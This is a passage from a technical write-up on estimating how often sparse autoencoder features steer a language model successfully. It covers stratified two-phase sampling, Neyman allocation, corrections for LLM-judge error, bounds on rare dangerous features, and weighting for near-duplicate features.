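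A sweep that records only multiple-choice answers could miss the damage a feature does to longer text. When Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token and read off a multiple-choice answer immediately, MMLU accuracy stayed the same at every coefficient, but it fell from 80 to 36 per cent when they steered every token. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that MMLU scores usually changed by no more than 0.5 per cent, even at strengths that made the model's writing incoherent.

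### What a sweep should record

For each feature and coefficient, a sweep should record at least the change in behaviour, the share of texts that the standard check flags, lexical diversity relative to normal, and the size of the push relative to the activation. It should also save the texts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen could recheck their results for lexical diversity only because they had saved the texts.

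The table shows how long this would take for a dictionary of 16,384 features, starting from one coefficient and ten prompts. The times assume ten completions a second. Rows two to four each build on the row before.

| Test | Effect on cost | Completions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coefficient, ten open-ended prompts | Starting point | 163,840 | 4.6 hours |
| Four coefficients, two of each sign | 4 times | 655,360 | 18 hours |
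| Ten more prompts with a fixed format, such as recipes | 2 times | 1,310,720 | 1.5 days |
| One joint run for each single run | 2 times | 2,621,440 | 3 days |
| 50 random directions, all coefficients and prompts | Added once | 4,000 | 7 minutes |
| 171 exam questions at one coefficient | Added for each feature | 2,801,664 | 3.2 days or more |

Random controls take little compute because all the features can share them, provided that every push has the same length. The joint runs should use that length too, so that a stronger effect can't come from a stronger push. Testing every pair of features on all 20 prompts and four coefficients would take about 10.7 billion completions, so each feature would need a fixed rule for choosing its partners, such as taking the two features with the most similar labels.

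Lexical diversity and repetition checks can run on existing completions, and an LLM judge adds one grade for each. Researchers can use these results to choose a coefficient for each feature, as *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recommends for other steering vectors, by ruling out strengths that break the text and then looking for the strongest effect within a limit on quality. The exam needs to come after this choice because running it at all four coefficients would take about 11.2 million completions, each with written reasoning.

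## Estimating a rate for the whole dictionary

Steering all 16,384 features in a dictionary, with joint runs and exam questions, would take about six days at ten completions a second. Output scores and neighbour density take far less work, so researchers can calculate them for every feature, but neither measures whether steering produces the intended behaviour. Survey statisticians have a standard way to combine a quick measurement of every item with a slower measurement of a sample.

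The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced this method, two-phase sampling, in 1938, according to *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021). Researchers record something easy to measure for a large part of a population, then use it to decide which members get the measurement that takes more effort. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes a medical use, in which an algorithm classifies every patient's record and people review only some of the charts.

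### From group rates to a dictionary rate

For an SAE, the procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate a cheap score for every live feature.
2. Divide the features into groups, called strata, by score.
3. Steer a random sample of features from each group.
4. Multiply each group's success rate by its share of the dictionary, and add the results.

If group $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of the dictionary and steering succeeds on a share $\hat p_h$ of its $n_h$ sampled features, the estimate and its standard error are

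$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\, \hat p_h \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\, \frac{\hat p_h (1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}$$

The numbers in the following example are invented. A dictionary has 16,384 live features, of which 20 per cent have high output scores and 80 per cent have low ones. Researchers steer 100 random features from each group, and an LLM judge counts 60 successes among the high scorers and 5 among the low scorers. Then

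$$\hat p = 0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.16$$

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{0.04 \times \frac{0.24}{100} + 0.64 \times \frac{0.0475}{100}} = 0.02$$

Steering works on about 16 per cent of the dictionary, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 12 to 20 per cent. If the researchers had steered only high scorers, they would have reported 60 per cent. If they had steered both groups but not weighted the results by each group's share of the dictionary, they would have reported 65 successes out of 200, or 32.5 per cent.

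A simple random sample of 200 features would give a standard error of about 2.6 points, and a sample of 336 would reduce it to 2 points.

The estimate stays unbiased even if the score is useless, because the weights depend only on group sizes. But a useless score makes the estimate less precise. If steering worked on 16 per cent of both groups, sampling 100 features from each would give a standard error of about 3 points, slightly larger than if the 200 features had been sampled without using the score.

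Researchers can estimate the group sizes by scoring a random 2,000 features instead of the whole dictionary. This would raise the standard error only from 2.00 to about 2.06 points. At six seconds per output score, scoring the sample would take a little over three hours instead of 27. For a dictionary with millions of live features, sampling may be the only practical option.

### How many features to steer in each group

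Neyman also worked out how to divide a fixed sample between groups. His method, Neyman allocation, makes each group's sample proportional to $W_h S_h$, where $S_h$ is the standard deviation of the outcome within the group. When the outcome is success or failure, $S_h$ is $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, which is largest when half the features succeed. In the example, $S_h$ is 0.49 for the high scorers and 0.22 for the low scorers, so the best split is 72 high scorers and 128 low scorers.

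| Design, 200 features in total | High scorers steered | Low scorers steered | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 40 | About 160 | 2.6 points |
| Groups, in proportion to size | 40 | 160 | 2.1 points |
| Groups, equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 2.0 points |
| Groups, Neyman allocation | 72 | 128 | 1.9 points |

Most of the gain comes from having groups at all. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found much the same with real data in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They sampled a model's answers for expensive human grading and used cheap automatic scores to form the groups. In eight comparisons based on human preferences, sampling without groups gave a mean squared error 7 to 62 per cent higher than sampling from ten score groups in proportion to their size. With the groups in place, the best linear adjustment using the same scores could reduce the error by only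 another 1 to 5 per cent.

Unequal allocation was riskier. When Liu and colleagues used the automatic scores to guess which groups varied most, the change in error across 19 question-answering systems ranged from a 49.5 per cent reduction to a 71.7 per cent increase. In the worst case, the top group's scores were nearly perfect, which implied little variation, so the rule cut its sample from 25 answers to 5. But only 77 per cent of that group's answers were good.

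A small pilot can mislead researchers in the same way. If they first steered 20 low-scoring features from the example, they would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no successes. The estimated standard deviation for that group would then be zero, and Neyman allocation would sample no more features from it, although it makes up four fifths of the dictionary. Setting a minimum sample for every group prevents this. For cases where the easily collected data are a weak guide, *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators with multiple parameters* (2025) describes sampling in several waves and adjusting the allocation after each.

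Adjusting the sample to early results can make the usual intervals too narrow. Liu and colleagues averaged the allocation from a pilot with the one from automatic scores and got lower errors for 17 of 19 systems, but their ordinary 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 per cent of the time. Sampling in proportion to size is slightly less precise in the example, but it needs no pilot and the standard error formula applies directly.

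### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far the example treats the judge's verdicts as correct. A judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of real successes that it passes, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of real failures that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

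$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the dictionary rate falls from 16 to about 13 per cent:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.16 + 0.95 - 1}{0.95 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.11}{0.85} \approx 0.129$$

The correction matters most for the low scorers. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 passes 5 per cent of failures, so 100 features that all failed would produce five apparent successes on average. Every success in that group could therefore be a false positive. But five successes in 100 are also compatible with a judged rate as high as 11 per cent. The true rate would then be about 7 per cent, or more than 900 features.

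Researchers can only learn the judge's error rates by having people check some cases. If people check $m_1$ real successes and $m_0$ real failures, separate from the steered sample, the formula that Lee and colleagues use gives

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{q_0+q_1-1}\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

With 100 checks each on failures and successes, the standard error rises from 2.0 to 3.3 points, and the interval runs from about 6 to 19 per cent. Since most features in the example fail, checking more failures than successes reduces the error. Lee and colleagues' rule would assign roughly 158 checks to failures and 42 to successes, for a standard error of 3.0 points.

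People need to choose these cases independently of the judge's verdict. If they checked only features the judge had passed, the judge would have missed every failure they found, and its specificity would appear to be zero.

With only 200 steered features, the correction has little benefit, because people could grade all 200 with the same number of checks. It becomes useful when the judge grades far more features than people can, but only if the judge is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to give a more precise estimate than the same number of human grades used directly. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

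### Different error rates in different groups

Using one sensitivity and one specificity for the whole dictionary could be a serious mistake. When a high-scoring feature fails, it may fill the text with the intended word, and a judge could mistake that for success more easily than the unchanged text from a low-scoring feature. The table shows how the example changes if the judge's specificity is 0.99 for low-scoring features and still 0.95 for high-scoring ones.

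| Features | Judged successes | Corrected, same specificity | Corrected, different specificities |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 60% | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| Low scorers | 5% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Whole dictionary | 16% | 12.9% | 16.5% |

A change of four points in specificity removes the entire correction, because it applies to 80 per cent of the dictionary.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem for comparisons between language models. He measured a judge's quality by Youden's $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect judging scores 1. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, $J$ was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In Fiedler's simulations,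 a shared correction did worse than no correction once $J$ differed by 0.3 between the models.

The bias grows as $J$ shrinks, because the formula divides by $J$. The invented judge's $J$ of 0.85 is optimistic for grading subtle changes of tone or stance. A steering study should therefore have people check cases from every score group and report $J$ for each group.

### Prediction-powered inference

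Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Researchers average the judge's verdicts on many cases, then subtract its average error on a smaller set that people have also graded. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimate as

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI}} = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\hat Y_j - Y_j\right)$$

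where $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's verdict on checked case $j$, $Y_j$ is the human one, and $\hat p$ is the share of unchecked cases that the judge passes. Suppose researchers steer 1,000 high-scoring features and a person grades a random 100 of them. The judge passes 60 per cent of the other 900 and 62 of the 100, while the person passes 66. The estimate is $0.60 - (0.62 - 0.66) = 0.64$.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human average and adds a multiple $\lambda$ of the difference between the judge's two averages:

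$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI++}} = \bar Y + \lambda\left(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{checked}}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate does not use the judge, and with $\lambda = 1$ it matches the first version. Chen and colleagues derive the $\lambda$ that minimises the variance. With the example's error rates, this is about 0.7 for the high scorers. If the low scorers have no real successes, it is zero for them, because every pass the judge gives them would be an error.

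Chen and colleagues also show that prediction-powered estimates are more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it remains valid when the share of successes differs between the checked cases and the rest, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Researchers who steer their own sample can avoid systematic differences of this kind by choosing the checked features at random within each group, so prediction-powered inference is probably the better choice for them. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines prediction-powered inference with separate groups and reports narrower intervals than those from human grades alone or from the same method without groups.

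### Rare failures

A few hundred features are enough to estimate how often a common outcome occurs, but not to rule out a rare one. If researchers steer 100 random features and none makes the model give dangerous instructions, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of such features in the dictionary is still about 3 per cent, or nearly 500 out of 16,384. If the judge also misses one dangerous answer in ten, the limit rises to about 540 features.

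The limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so researchers would need to steer about 3,000 features to bring it down to one feature in a thousand. If the dictionary contained ten dangerous features, they would need to steer about 4,200 features for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If it contained only one, they would need to steer 95 per cent of the dictionary for the same chance.

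Sampling more heavily from suspicious features helps only if the quick score used to flag them predicts danger well. Finding no failures among 1,000 high-scoring features would not lower the upper limit on the number of dangerous low-scoring ones. If researchers had steered only 100 low-scoring features without a failure, up to about 390 features in that group could still be dangerous.

False positives are also harder to handle when the outcome is rare. If the real rate is one in 1,000, a judge with a specificity of 0.95 would flag about 50 harmless features for every real case. The simplest solution is for a person to read every flagged case, which would be feasible because there would be few enough of them.

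### Near-duplicates and the choice of weights

The weighted rate counts every feature equally, but a dictionary may contain several near-copies of the same feature. Suppose steering works on 200 of 1,000 features. If those 200 consist of 50 sets of four near-copies and the 800 failures are all distinct, steering works on 50 of 850 distinct features, or about 6 per cent instead of 20.

To count directions instead of features, researchers can weight each sampled feature by one divided by its number of copies in the dictionary, counting itself. A direction with four copies is four times as likely to be sampled at random as a direction with one, and the weighting corrects for this.

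This requires a rule for what counts as a copy. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that comparisons based on decoder directions, activation patterns, effects on output and written explanations can disagree. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues for comparing decoder directions, because similar encoders may reflect the pressure for sparsity instead of shared meaning. The choice may matter less for close matches. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two GPT-2 dictionaries and found that decoder and activation similarity agreed well when decoder similarity exceeded 0.5.

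Decoder directions are the natural choice for comparing features when steering by addition, because two features with the same direction and length have exactly the same effect at the same coefficient. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) measures redundancy as the share of features whose closest neighbour has a cosine similarity above 0.9. Two directions of length one with a similarity of 0.9 differ by a vector of length $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.45$, so features near this threshold could still have different effects. Steering with a few dozen such pairs would show whether they behave alike.

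Researchers could also weight features by how often they fire. If features in the example's high group fire on 0.1 per cent of tokens and those in the low group on 1 per cent, the rate per firing is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.001 \times 0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.01 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.001 + 0.8 \times 0.01} \approx 0.063$$

This assumes that, within each group, success is unrelated to frequency. The 6 per cent figure would suit someone who looks at the features active on a passage and wants to know how many of them can be used to steer the model, while the 16 per cent figure would suit someone who picks features from a list.

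Weighting features by how often they fire makes the result depend on the text used to measure frequency, and it gives a few features far more influence than the rest. A feature that fires on 97 per cent of tokens, like the one for climate change that Ronge and colleagues found, would count as much as 970 features that each fire on 0.1 per cent. Researchers should put such features in a separate group and steer all of them, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the sample happened to include one.

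### Prompts, coefficients and seeds

The standard error of 2 points accounts only for variation from the choice of features. If all 200 features are tested on the same prompts, an unusual set of prompts shifts every result. If the rate had a standard deviation of 3 points across sets of prompts, the total standard error would be $\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.6$ points, and steering more features could never bring it below 3.

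A simple remedy is to draw different random prompts for each feature from a large pool, so that much of the error from the choice of prompts averages out across features. The only extra computation is an unsteered completion for each prompt in the pool, and all the features can share these completions. The result still applies only to prompts like those in the pool.

The coefficient needs a rule fixed in advance, and the rate then describes only features steered by that rule.

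To make a claim about SAEs trained in a certain way, researchers have to count each dictionary as one observation. Suppose three seeds give rates of 13, 16 and 22 per cent. The average is 17 per cent, but with only three dictionaries the 95 per cent interval extends about 11 percentage points each way. Steering more features in each dictionary would barely narrow the interval if the rates really differ between seeds. In experiments on Pythia 160M, Paulo and Belrose found that features from different seeds became less similar as dictionaries grew and more similar with longer training. Nobody has shown whether steering rates follow the same pattern.

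### When a user needs one reliable feature

Someone who wants to steer a model towards one subject may object that an average over 16,384 features is of little use to them, since they will test their chosen feature anyway.

This objection is strong, because a sampling design that estimates averages well may be worse for finding the best candidate. When Liu and colleagues used automatic scores to allocate their human grades, their estimates were more accurate than with proportional sampling for 13 of 19 systems. But they identified the best system in only 97.2 per cent of trials, compared with 99.1 per cent under proportional sampling.

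Ranking features by easily computed statistics doesn't guarantee that any single feature will steer cleanly either. In the held-out GPT-2 test in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, the features that Duan predicted would steer cleanly had an average stability only 0.032 higher than randomly chosen controls, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between the groups is real, but it is little help in predicting how any one feature will steer.

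However, how far a user can trust the same successful test result depends on the success rate in the feature's group. In the example, about 65 per cent of high scorers really work after correction. When the judge passes one of them, the chance that it is a real success is $0.90 \times 0.647 / 0.60$, or 97 per cent. If only 2 per cent of low scorers worked, the judge would pass 6.7 per cent of them, and only 27 per cent of those passes would be real.

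The group rates also help a user plan a search. On average, they would need to try one or two high-scoring features to find one that works, or about 50 low-scoring features if the true rate in that group is 2 per cent. These figures assume that any working feature will do, so a search for a feature on a particular subject could take much longer or fail.

Once the user has a candidate feature, they need to sample prompts instead of features. If the feature works on all 300 prompts in a random sample, it probably fails on fewer than 1 per cent of prompts of that kind. A survey of the dictionary cannot replace this test, and the result does not support any claim about the other 16,383 features.
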